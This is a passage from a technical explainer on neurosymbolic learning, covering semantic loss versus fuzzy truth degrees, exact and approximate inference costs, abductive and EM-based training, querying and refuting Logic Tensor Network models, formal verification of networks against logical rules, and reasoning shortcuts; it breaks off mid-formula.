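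A semantic loss can also help a network learn from unlabelled images. For example, a rule may require that exactly one of two classes is correct. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy this rule with probability 0.5, and outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy it with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The penalty falls as this probability rises, so it pushes the network to commit to one class. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and the rest unlabelled, adding the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. However, a penalty that rewards confident predictions without using logic reached 96.3%, so the logic accounts for only a small part of the gain.

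### Where the two readings disagree

The product connectives also give "red light or pedestrian" the value 0.92, since 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. Their result equals the probability whenever the atoms are independent and each occurs once in the formula. If an atom occurs twice, they treat the two occurrences as independent events.

The last two formulas in this table are logically equivalent. Both mean "if B then C, and otherwise A". The probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.25 for C come from *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024), which uses them with the first of the two formulas.

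| Formula | Product truth degree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red light or pedestrian | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A or not A, with A at 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (A or B) and (not B or C) | 0.509 | 0.475 |
| (B and C) or (not B and A) | 0.464 | 0.475 |

With truth degrees, rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can change its value and gradient. But Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent formulas have the same semantic loss. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) adds that these truth degrees have no sound interpretation as probabilities.

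Mutually exclusive atoms cause a similar discrepancy. If a softmax assigns probability 0.5 to a digit being a 3 and 0.5 to it being an 8, then "it is a 3 or an 8" has probability 1 but a truth degree of only 0.75 under product logic.

A second consequence is that truth values can maximize satisfaction without forming a Boolean model, which is an assignment of true and false that satisfies the rules. The Łukasiewicz version of "A or B or C" is min(a + b + c, 1). If all three atoms have the value 0.4, the formula has the value 1, but all three atoms round to false. This can't happen with the product connectives alone, because a formula reaches 1 only if the rounded atoms satisfy it.

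With the generalised means, the problem returns in a milder form. Suppose the rules for two objects are "at least one is a cat" and "they are not both cats". With p = 1 for "there exists" and p = 2 for combining the rules, the Boolean model with values 1 and 0 has a satisfaction of 0.65. Values of 1 and 0.2 have a satisfaction of 0.68, so training would move the second object's value away from the correct answer of 0. By contrast, if the rules have probability 1, every assignment to which the network gives a non-zero probability satisfies them, so rounding always gives a model.

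Xu and colleagues also tried two fuzzy versions of the exactly-one rule, but neither gave a usable training signal. One had the value 1 whatever the network returned, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1.

### The cost of an exact sum

With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, the sum ranges over $2^k$ assignments, and with two handwritten four-digit numbers, it ranges over $10^8$. Computing such sums is called *weighted model counting*, and it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Maene and colleagues show that computing the exact gradients is just as hard, and that even approximating them with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard. By contrast, the computation needed for a fuzzy loss grows only linearly with the size of the instantiated rules, according to the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial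 Intelligence* (2021).

The standard remedy, *knowledge compilation*, rewrites the rules in a form that makes the sum easy to compute. The last formula in the table above already has this form. Its two halves can't both be true, so their probabilities add. No atom occurs twice within a half, so the probabilities inside each half multiply. The total is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475. These additions and multiplications form an *arithmetic circuit*, which the system compiles once and then evaluates for every image in time proportional to the circuit's size. But the circuit can be exponentially larger than the original rules.

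*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the whole circuit by fixing one concept at a time and stopping as soon as the label is certain. In the driving example, the car must stop if there is a red light, so the search adds 0.9 without checking for pedestrians. It then examines the remaining 0.1, where the probability of a pedestrian is 0.2, and arrives at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The first step alone shows that the answer lies between 0.9 and 1, and the approximate version of the method returns such certified bounds when its time runs out.

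Valentin and colleagues tested these methods on adding two handwritten numbers. Each cell gives the accuracy on sums and the reasoning time per example during training:

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timed out |
| DPNL, time limit | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
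| A-NeSI | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

A-NeSI trains a second neural network to approximate the sum, which keeps it fast at any length. Its accuracy here reflects a short training time, which is also why its figure is higher for eight digits, where every method trained for longer. The A-NeSI paper reported 92.6% for four digits with much more training. DPNL's 72.3% at eight digits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

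Exact computation doesn't always improve accuracy much, either. On the leaf-classification task described earlier, exact DPNL reached 80.8% and ISED, which estimates its gradients from samples, reached 79.6%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

Sampling works worst at the start of training, because an untrained network spreads its probability over so many assignments that a random sample almost never satisfies the rules. In an experiment on four-digit addition, Maene and colleagues found that sampled gradients became accurate approximations only after about 700 training steps, when the network had become more confident. They also show that for large problems the network may have to classify nearly all the concepts correctly before sampling becomes reliable.

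Other projects speed up the arithmetic. KLay (2025) rearranges circuits to run in parallel on graphics processors, and Lobster (2026) compiles logic programs for the same hardware. Marra and colleagues note that faster hardware doesn't remove the combinatorial growth.

### Training without differentiating the rules

All the methods so far compute a gradient through the rules. *Abductive learning* instead uses the rules to produce training labels for the concepts. The network predicts the concepts. If its predictions don't fit the known answer, a logical reasoner looks for the closest assignment that does. The network trains on that assignment as if it were correct, and the cycle repeats. Because the reasoner only has to find consistent assignments, it can be any logic program or solver, and the rules keep their ordinary true-or-false meaning. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic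 Perturbation Prediction* (2025) applies this approach to biology, where the data and the existing knowledge base can disagree.

The weak point is that the reasoner may choose the wrong one of several consistent assignments. Suppose two images show a 3 and an 8, their sum is given as 11, and the network reads them as 3 and 7. Changing one digit gives either 3 and 8 or 4 and 7, and both fit the sum. If the reasoner picks 4 and 7, the network trains on two wrong labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that later rounds can reinforce such a mistake.

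A system can weight all the consistent assignments by their probability instead of committing to one. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) does this with expectation maximisation, a classical method for learning with hidden variables. In the driving example, knowing that the correct decision is "stop" raises the probability of a red light from 0.9 to 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978, and that of a pedestrian from 0.2 to 0.2/0.92 ≈ 0.217. The network then trains towards these two values as fixed targets.

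Seibt and colleagues prove that, if the updated probabilities are exact, using them as targets gives the same gradient as differentiating through the rules. For a sigmoid output, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is the target minus the prediction, which is 0.078 for the red light. Differentiating log 0.92 directly gives (0.8/0.92) × 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.078. For the pedestrian, both calculations give 0.017.

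In practice, the method saves time and memory. For adding two 15-digit numbers, training took 2 minutes instead of 8, with similar accuracy (74.9% against 72.8%). At 100 digits, peak memory fell from 91 to 36 gigabytes, though neither version got much more than a tenth of the sums right. The method can also use approximate reasoners, but its results depend on their quality. One reasoner that worked on 4 × 4 Sudoku grids failed on 9 × 9 grids. Even at four digits, training on only the most probable assignment gave an average accuracy of 33%, compared with 93% for the weighted version. This suggests that committing to one assignment too early reduces accuracy, although abductive learning systems differ in how they choose.

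Weighting the assignments doesn't remove the danger of reinforcement. In the driving example, the red light was already the more probable explanation for stopping, and it received the larger update. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) analyses this feedback for yes-or-no concepts in a simplified model whose updates follow the gradient of the semantic loss. If any two consistent assignments differ in at least two places and the training steps are small enough, the network's concept labels can no longer change, right or wrong, once it gives more than half of its probability to consistent assignments. In the paper's image experiments, networks trained with SGD and Adam, two standard forms of gradient descent, settled on different concept labels given the same data and rules.

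### Which systems obey the rules at run time

A network trained with a logical rule may still break it after training. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find shortest paths on a small grid, using a semantic loss to encode the rule that its output must be a valid path. The loss raised the share of valid paths on test examples from 7.0% to 69.9%, so about three in ten outputs still broke the rule.

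| System | Are the rules used at run time? | Can the output break them? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | yes, to compute label probabilities | no |
| Abductive learning | yes, to derive the label from the concepts | no |
| Logic Tensor Networks | yes, to choose the label with the highest satisfaction | yes, if the most probable concepts already break a rule |
| Semantic loss | no | yes |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | yes, inside the network's output layer | no |

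The last row shows the method from *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022), which gives probability only to outputs that satisfy the rules. It relies on compiled circuits, so it shares their computational demands. In the comparison by Seibt and colleagues, it found 78.2% of shortest paths on 12 × 12 maps but timed out on 30 × 30 maps.

These guarantees connect the label to the predicted concepts, not to the road, so they don't help if the network misses a pedestrian.

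Systems that apply the same rule can also produce different decisions. Suppose the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network returns 0.4 for each. DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. Abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks first pick the most probable concepts, which are no red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. Stopping seems better, but it is awkward to explain, because the most probable single description of the scene has neither a red light nor a pedestrian.

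### Choosing between the readings

When the network assigns every concept a probability of 0 or 1, all these systems give the same results as ordinary logic. The choice of system matters during training and for uncertain inputs.

Probabilities are the better default when each concept is either present or absent and the number of assignments is manageable. The value of a rule then doesn't depend on its phrasing, and a value such as 0.92 can be tested against data, since about 92% of the images with that value should require stopping. DeepProbLog or an output layer is preferable to the semantic loss if breaking a rule is unacceptable. The semantic loss is enough if the rules mainly serve to improve learning and the trained system has to be small and fast.

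Truth degrees suit concepts that are matters of degree. Van Krieken and colleagues note that people often use fuzzy logic for vague terms such as "tall person", and a person can be somewhat tall without anyone being uncertain about their height. Truth degrees also take little computation even when a rule has very many instances, and they cover continuous quantities, such as the predicted house prices, which have no finite list of assignments to sum over. Designers who use them should write each rule with as few repeated atoms as possible and check the rounded predictions against the original rules.

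Abductive learning and expectation maximisation are most useful when a good solver for the rules already exists but is hard to differentiate through. Expectation maximisation, which trains on weighted labels, is the safer of the two if the solver can provide them.

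## Querying a trained model and testing what its rules imply

After training, every symbol has a numerical meaning, so we can compute a truth degree for any formula in the language, including formulas that were not in the knowledge base. This truth degree holds only for that trained model. Other parameter values may satisfy the same rules equally well but give the formula a different truth degree, so a single evaluation is not enough to establish what the rules imply.

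### Four types of query

Badreddine and colleagues distinguish queries by what one evaluates, a formula or a term, and by whether the objects were part of the training data:

| Query | Evaluates | Objects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth query | a formula | known | the degree to which person n smokes |
| Value query | a term | known | the learned vector for person n |
| Generalisation truth query | a formula | new | the species of flowers held back for testing |
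| Generalisation value query | a term | new | the predicted prices of the 84 houses left out of training |

Querying a closed formula returns one number, while querying "x and y are friends" for the 14 people in the smoking example returns a 14 × 14 table. Ordinary test accuracy is a generalisation truth query followed by a threshold. One evaluates the predicate on the test examples, counts values above 0.5 as "yes" and compares these answers with the labels.

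### Queries to the crab and smokers models

The crab classifier has four outputs, for blue, orange, male and female. While it trained, Badreddine and colleagues tracked the truth degrees of three formulas that were not in the knowledge base:

- if a crab is blue, it is not orange;
- if a crab is blue, it is orange;
- if a crab is blue, it is male.

An untrained network already gives all three statements a truth value of about 0.75, so the starting values are uninformative. During training, "blue crabs are not orange" moved towards true, and the other two moved towards false.

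The rise in the truth value of "blue crabs are not orange" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the query restates the training rule "no crab is both blue and orange", with a stricter setting for "for all". If $a$ and $b$ are the truth degrees of "blue" and "orange", the product connectives give the query the value $1 - a + a(1 - b) = 1 - ab$, which is also the value of the training rule. "Blue crabs are male" is a more independent test, because no rule connects colour with sex. The dataset has 50 crabs for each combination of colour and sex, so half of the blue crabs are female and the formula should be false.

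The truth degree of a "for all" statement depends on the exponent $p$ in the mean that computes it. With a perfect classifier, "blue crabs are male" fails for 50 of the 200 crabs, so its truth degree is 0.75 at $p = 1$ and 0.24 at $p = 5$. Badreddine and colleagues used $p = 5$ for queries because they wanted exceptions to count for more. They trained with $p = 2$ because a strong focus on outliers tends to trap training in local optima.

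Two queries to the smokers model again used $p = 5$. "Everyone with cancer smokes" approached true, and "if either of two people has cancer, they are friends" approached false. The knowledge base contains the rule that smokers have cancer, but it doesn't imply the converse. For example, person k is a non-smoker with no health record. If the model assigned cancer to k and changed nothing else, no formula in the knowledge base would become less true, but "everyone with cancer smokes" would fall to 0.41 or lower because it would fail completely for one of the 14 people. Its high truth degree therefore comes from how the trained networks happened to generalise.

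### What "for all" covers

Suppose a formula is fully true for every object in a sample except one, for which it is fully false. The truth degree of "for all" is then:

| Exponent | 1 failure in 100 | 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| p = 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| p = 5 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

A truth degree for a universal statement therefore cannot be interpreted without its exponent. If every instance is either fully true or fully false, the share of failures is $(1 - t)^p$, where $t$ is the truth degree. For example, a truth degree of 0.60 at $p = 5$ means that $0.4^5$, or about 1%, of instances fail. This calculation does not work for intermediate values, because a statement whose instances are all true to degree 0.60 also scores 0.60, whatever the exponent. It is safer to look at the number of failures and the worst instance as well.

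Even a truth degree of 1 covers only the objects in the sample. "Every blue crab is not orange" refers only to the blue crabs among those 200. If a rule holds for 100 cases drawn at random from those the system will meet, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no failures about one time in 20 ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). A generalisation query tests more objects, but still only a finite list.

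### Querying for unfairness, then adding rules

Querying is useful for finding faults that further training can repair. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, built a procedure around this idea:

1. Train a classifier on the data and any initial rules.
2. Evaluate formulas that describe how it ought to behave. If a formula's truth degree is below a threshold chosen by the user, add it to the knowledge base.
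3. Apply SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and look for problems that the queries missed. In one of their examples, SHAP revealed that the model used reported income differently for men and women.
4. Continue training from the saved parameters with the enlarged knowledge base, and repeat if necessary.

The survey *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) describes the three datasets the researchers used. Adult is for predicting income, German for credit risk, and COMPAS for whether a defendant will reoffend. The protected attribute was gender in the first two and race in COMPAS. When the researchers trained the classifier without fairness rules, the protected and unprotected groups received noticeably different results. They queried this classifier and used its truth degrees as a rough measure of which people were similar. They then added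 rules requiring the same outcome for protected and unprotected people within each group of similar people.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez measured fairness in two ways. *Demographic parity* compares the share of positive decisions in two groups, and the difference should be close to 0. *Disparate impact* is the ratio of the two shares, which should be close to 1. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.8. If a bank approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.6, so the bank fails both tests.

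With the added rules, the classifiers satisfied both metrics. Their accuracy was on average 7.1% higher than that of an earlier neural method that builds fairness into the loss function. Both methods are designed to be fair, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fairness rules reduced accuracy.

The metrics are a better measure of success than the rules' truth degrees. Suppose the rule "x gets a positive decision if and only if y does" is evaluated with the product connectives. Two applicants who both score 0.5 satisfy it only to degree 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. Applicants who score 1 and 0.8 satisfy it to degree 0.80, although the model treats them differently. Maximising the rule's truth degree therefore rewards confident scores as well as equal ones.

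Fairness between groups is also unusually easy to check. The protected attribute is recorded in the data and the classifier's output is the decision of interest, so the check doesn't depend on whether any intermediate concept means what its name suggests.

### Logical consequence at a threshold

In classical logic, a formula follows from a knowledge base if it is true in every interpretation that makes the knowledge base true. Badreddine and colleagues adapt this definition to Real Logic. Since training rarely reaches a satisfaction of exactly 1, they choose a threshold $q$ between ½ and 1 and count anything at or above it as true. A formula φ is then a *logical consequence* of the theory $\langle K, G(\cdot \mid \theta), \Theta\rangle$ if, for every θ in Θ,

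$$\operatorname{SatAgg}_{\psi \in K}\, G(\psi \mid \theta) \ge q \quad\text{implies}\quad G(\phi \mid \theta) \ge q.$$

Because the definition ranges over the hypothesis space Θ, the same formulas can have different consequences in different architectures. The three axioms for the Iris flowers state only that each labelled flower belongs to the species on its label. With a softmax output, "no flower is both a setosa and a virginica" always has a truth degree of at least 0.75, so at $q = 0.75$ it follows from the axioms, and would follow even from an empty knowledge base. With separate sigmoids it doesn't follow, because a network that returns 1 for every species satisfies all three axioms completely but makes the statement false.

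When satisfaction is an average, this definition also means that an axiom can fail to be a consequence of its own knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base consists of two axioms, A and B, and $q$ is 0.95. If A has a truth degree of 0.93 and B of 1, the usual SatAgg with $p = 2$ gives a satisfaction just over 0.95. The knowledge base counts as true but A does not, so A is not a consequence of it. With more axioms, a single axiom can fall further below $q$. One axiom in 100 can have a truth degree of 0.5 while the others are fully true, and satisfaction is still 0.95. Using the minimum instead of the average would solve this problem, because satisfaction would then reach $q$ only if every axiom did. But the minimum passes a gradient to only one formula at a time, so it suits checking better than training.

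### Does "A or B" imply A?

Checking the definition directly would mean examining every θ in Θ, which is usually infinite. The simplest shortcut is to train the model several times and query φ after each run. Badreddine and colleagues call φ a *brave* consequence if it is true in all of the best-satisfying groundings. They use a very small example to show how this approach can fail.

The knowledge base contains only the formula "A or B", and the question is whether A follows. It clearly doesn't, since B might be true and A false. The parameters are simply the truth degrees $a$ and $b$, both of which start at 0, and $q$ is 0.95. Training maximises

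$$G(A \lor B) = a + b - ab,$$

whose derivatives are $1 - b$ with respect to $a$ and $1 - a$ with respect to $b$. They are equal at the start, so $a$ and $b$ rise together until both reach 1. All ten runs ended there. Querying A afterwards gives 1 every time, which suggests, wrongly, that "A or B" implies A.

The objective is equally satisfied at $a = 0$, $b = 1$, but training never reaches that point because nothing rewards a low value of $a$. The symmetrical start also contributes. With small gradient steps from $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, $b$ would reach 1 when $a$ was only about 0.31, and the query would give the right answer. Varied starting points help, but with thousands of parameters, one cannot tell whether a few dozen runs have covered the relevant possibilities.

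The alternative is *refutation*, a search for a counterexample, meaning a grounding that satisfies the knowledge base but makes φ false. The search minimises the truth degree of φ plus a penalty that applies when the knowledge base's satisfaction is below the threshold $q$. A fixed penalty would have no gradient, so Badreddine and colleagues use one that grows with the shortfall. In this example, the penalty is $10\,(0.95 - G(A \lor B))$ below the threshold and almost constant above it.

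At the start, the penalty dominates. The objective's derivative is 1 − 10 = −9 with respect to $a$ and −10 with respect to $b$, so minimising it raises both values, $b$ slightly faster. Once "A or B" is true enough, the penalty nearly vanishes and the search lowers $a$. If this makes "A or B" less true, the penalty returns and the search raises $b$ further. The search ends at $a = 0$, $b = 1$, which is a counterexample.

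Readers can verify this result without trusting the search by evaluating the two formulas at the final parameters, where "A or B" has a truth degree of 1 and A has a truth degree of 0. These values establish the result for this hypothesis space and this threshold.

A search that finds no counterexample is much weaker evidence. Badreddine and colleagues show that φ is a consequence if it is still at or above $q$ at the objective's lowest possible value. In practice, they treat φ as a consequence when the search fails, but gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a local optimum and cannot recognise the global one. A search may also end without satisfying the knowledge base. If no grounding can bring the knowledge base to $q$, every formula follows, but a search that got stuck would give the same result.

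A proof has to cover all parameter values without searching through them, for example by using algebra. "A and B" implies A at every threshold because $ab$ is never greater than $a$. However, few formulas about large networks reduce to a one-line inequality.

### An early test of deduction

Before Badreddine and colleagues proposed refutation, *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning* (Bianchi and Hitzler, 2019) tested how well trained models answered queries that require deduction. It used the 2016 version of Logic Tensor Networks, so its figures are mainly of historical interest, but the errors it found are still instructive.

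One task was to complete a taxonomy of 25 classes, for example by inferring that cats are animals. The training facts were the direct links, such as "cat is a subclass of feline", and the axioms stated that the subclass relation is transitive, that no class is a subclass of itself, and that two classes are never subclasses of each other. The best model reached a satisfaction of 0.99 but an F1 score of only 0.64, and only 0.51 on the facts that were not given. Its accuracy was 0.89, little better than the 0.85 that a classifier gets by always answering "no", since most pairs of classes are unrelated.

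The model missed 26 of the 81 true pairs. These are failures of deduction, since every true pair was either given or follows from the facts and axioms. The 25 classes produce 15,625 instances of the transitivity rule, and most hold vacuously, which probably helps explain the high satisfaction.

At least some of the 36 false positives come from missing knowledge rather than faulty deduction. For instance, the model inferred that cats are birds. Nothing in the knowledge base contradicts this, because the axioms allow a class to have several superclasses and the training data contained no negative facts. Bianchi and Hitzler scored every pair outside the completed taxonomy as false, but did not give the model that assumption.

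In the other task, the model received 22 parent–child links among 17 people and had to learn the predicate *ancestor* from axioms alone. It scored an F1 of 0.77 overall and 0.62 on ancestors who were not parents. For these more distant ancestors, it predicted 22 correct pairs and 25 incorrect ones.

Adding two more axioms raised the precision on distant ancestors by 0.19. One of them, "a parent of a parent is an ancestor", already follows from the original axioms, so a theorem prover could prove nothing more with it. It can still help a Logic Tensor Network, because it provides a direct gradient for a conclusion that the model would otherwise have to reach through an intermediate step.

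### Verification with specification networks

Refutation varies the parameters while the data stay fixed, whereas *formal verification* takes a trained network with fixed weights and tries to prove a property for infinitely many inputs. The classic example is robustness, which means that small changes to an image never change its label.

Rules about concepts such as "stop sign" are harder to verify, because the verifier needs a mathematical definition of the concept. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use a second network as the definition. Suppose network $f$ controls a car, and a *specification network* $g$ detects stop signs. The rule "the car slows down at stop signs" becomes

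$$\text{for every image } x:\quad g(x) = \text{yes} \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

To prove the rule, their tool gives every neuron in both networks a variable and writes an equation that computes its value from the previous layer. It then adds the negation of the rule, that $g$ answers "yes" and $f$ does something other than decelerate, and passes everything to Marabou, a solver for such constraints. Any solution contains an image that breaks the rule. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the rule holds for every possible image. (The paper's theorem has "satisfiable" here, but the argument requires "unsatisfiable".) Unlike a gradient search, the solver can prove the rule, although it may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

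Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with three kinds of property:

- If the specification network recognises a given class, the main network outputs that class.
- If an image resembles the training data, the main network classifies it with high confidence.
- Two networks with different weights give the same outputs, up to a small error.

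For the digits, one task ran out of time and all the others produced counterexamples. For the traffic signs, the solver proved the class property for every network and found counterexamples to the other two properties. Xie and colleagues think the class property held because the traffic-sign images were only 16 × 16 pixels. A useful further check is to have the solver find at least one image on which $g$ outputs "yes", which would rule out vacuous truth.

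The networks were tiny, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each. The experiments ran on a laptop with a 30-minute limit per task, and Xie and colleagues were not aiming for large scale.

A proof about every possible array of pixels also covers many arrays that don't resemble real images. When Xie and colleagues checked the confidence property without restricting it to realistic images, the counterexamples were mostly random noise. They restricted it with an *autoencoder*, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and usually reproduces unfamiliar inputs poorly. Requiring a small reproduction error produced counterexamples that looked much more like digits and were more useful for finding faults.

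The proof relates the car's network to $g$, so it covers real stop signs only as far as $g$ recognises them. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistake. Marconato and colleagues mention this kind of verification among the applications that a wrongly grounded concept would undermine.

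### Rules that survive small changes to an image

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify a narrower property on much larger networks. Their system reads a dashcam image with two networks. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules are that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it must do exactly one of braking and accelerating. Compiling these rules into an arithmetic circuit gives the probability that they hold:

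$$P = (1 - p_{\text{car}})(1 - p_{\text{red}})\,p_{\text{accelerate}} + p_{\text{brake}}.$$

An image passes the check if $P$ stays above 0.5 for every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value.

Finding the exact minimum of $P$ is very hard in general. Even when the ranges of the networks' outputs are known, finding it may require trying every combination of their upper and lower limits, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional output. Manginas and colleagues instead use *interval bound propagation*, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every number through the networks and then through the circuit.

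Suppose the changes to the image allow values of 0.1 to 0.2 for a car in front, 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light, 0.6 to 0.9 for braking and 0.1 to 0.4 for accelerating. The method's lower limit for $P$ is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 ≈ 0.65, so the image passes. The true minimum is about 0.79, because the method treats the ranges for braking and accelerating as unrelated, when the two values add up to 1 and so cannot both be at their lowest.

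The method is therefore *sound*, meaning that an image that passes has the property, but not *complete*. If braking and accelerating could each range from 0.1 to 0.9, with the other ranges unchanged, the lower limit would be 0.15 and the image would fail, even though the true minimum is 0.53.

The dashcam images have 240 × 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 input values, and both networks have six layers. The check took about 0.09 seconds per image:

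| Largest change to a pixel value (ε) | Images that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest ε in the table is about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004. An incomplete method can fail to prove the property for images that have it, so the 0% doesn't mean that such small changes break the rules. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to verify would pass for much larger changes.

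They used the digit-addition task to measure how much precision the approximation loses in the rule-based part of the system. With five digits and ε = 0.001, 76.7% of the examples passed, compared with 78.3% when an exact solver handled the circuit. For larger perturbations, the exact solver could not verify any five-digit example within 72 hours. Marabou, the solver that Xie and colleagues used, needed an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit classifier without any rules.

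The formula for $P$ also shows how weak the verified rule is. On a clear road, both actions satisfy it, so $P$ is close to 1 whatever the car does. A car that always braked would satisfy the rule on every image. And if the detector misses a red light, $P$ can be close to 1 while the car accelerates through it. Marra and colleagues note that such guarantees apply to what the user wants only if the specification captures it and the symbols keep their intended meaning.

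### Specifications read through a vision-language model

Xie and colleagues need a specification network for every concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CLIP to derive every concept from its name. CLIP maps images and text to vectors in the same space, so the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a caption's vector measures how well the caption fits the image.

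Their specification language has two basic predicates. One states which class the classifier predicts, and the other states that one concept is stronger in an image than another. For example:

$$\text{predict}(x, \text{truck}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

This requires wheels to be more strongly present than ears whenever the classifier predicts "truck". If the requirement isn't met, the classifier may be identifying trucks for the wrong reasons.

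The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine between the image's vector and the average vector of several captions that mention the concept. CLIP's image encoder is a large network, and including it would make verification much harder. Mangal and colleagues instead learn an *affine* map, a linear map plus a constant, from the classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's image vectors. They then check the specification on the classifier's internal vectors rather than on the pixels.

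If $v$ is the mapped image vector, and $w$ and $e$ are the vectors for wheels and ears scaled to length 1, then "wheels > ears" means $v \cdot (w - e) > 0$, which is a linear inequality because the length of $v$ cancels out. If the classifier's last layer is linear, "the prediction is truck" is also a set of linear inequalities, and checking the rule over a simple region of internal vectors becomes a standard optimisation problem.

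Mangal and colleagues demonstrate the method on a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, trained to sort images into the ten classes of the RIVAL10 dataset. The user chooses which inputs the guarantee covers, which can be a list of test images or a whole region of internal vectors. Such a region may include vectors that no photograph would produce, so a counterexample from it doesn't necessarily correspond to a real image.

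The guarantee also depends on CLIP and on the affine map, which only approximates the relation between the two sets of vectors. CLIP's concept labels can be unreliable, as the earlier comparison with human annotators showed, so Mangal and colleagues check statistically that the concept strengths agree with human understanding. Their specifications compare concepts only with each other, so an image with no wheels can still satisfy "wheels > ears" if it fits captions about wheels slightly better than captions about ears.

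## Why satisfying the rules does not settle what a symbol means

Queries and proofs about a rule such as "the car stops for pedestrians" are informative only if the network called *Pedestrian* responds to pedestrians. Training often does not ensure this, because several meanings of the concepts can lead to the same labels. A *reasoning shortcut* is a grounding that gets the concepts wrong but still produces labels that are correct and consistent with the rules.

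### The car and the ambulance

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a driving example, in which the rule is that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data are dashcam images labeled "stop" or "go". If the output named "red light" is high exactly when the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and the output named "pedestrian" is always 0, the car makes the right decision for every image. More images would not rule out this grounding, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians.

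Now someone installs the same concept extractor (the network that maps images to concepts) in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light as long as there is no pedestrian on the road:

| Scene | "Red light" output | "Pedestrian" output | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | goes | goes |
| Red light | 1 | 0 | stops | goes |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | stops | goes (wrong) |
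| Both | 1 | 0 | stops | goes (wrong) |

Here the labels carry too little information to distinguish the two concepts, even though the data contain no errors and the rule is correct. In the earlier example with a frozen pedestrian predicate, by contrast, one network's mistakes caused another to learn the wrong concept.

In the three-image task from Marra and colleagues, the first two predicted digits must add up to the third. This rule leaves the meaning of the digits open in a different way, because a network can satisfy it by labelling every image 0. They call this a problem of *identifiability*, meaning that the training signal does not determine a unique solution.

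Let $h(d)$ be the digit that the network outputs for images of the digit $d$, and suppose the training data cover every sum up to 9. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the rule requires $h(0) + h(0) = h(0)$, so $h(0) = 0$. Adding 1 repeatedly gives $h(d) = d \cdot h(1)$. Since $h(9) = 9 \cdot h(1)$ cannot exceed 9, $h(1)$ is either 0 or 1. Exactly two solutions therefore satisfy the rule, one in which the network classifies every digit correctly and one in which it classifies every image as 0.

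### Counting the possible groundings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a task before training anything. Let $g$ be the true concepts of an input, for example "no red light, one pedestrian", and let $c$ be the concepts that the network reports. The map α takes $g$ to $c$. In the table above, α turns "pedestrian only" into "red light only". The function β represents the rules, so it takes concepts and returns a label. The number of shortcuts is

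$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} \; - \; 1,$$

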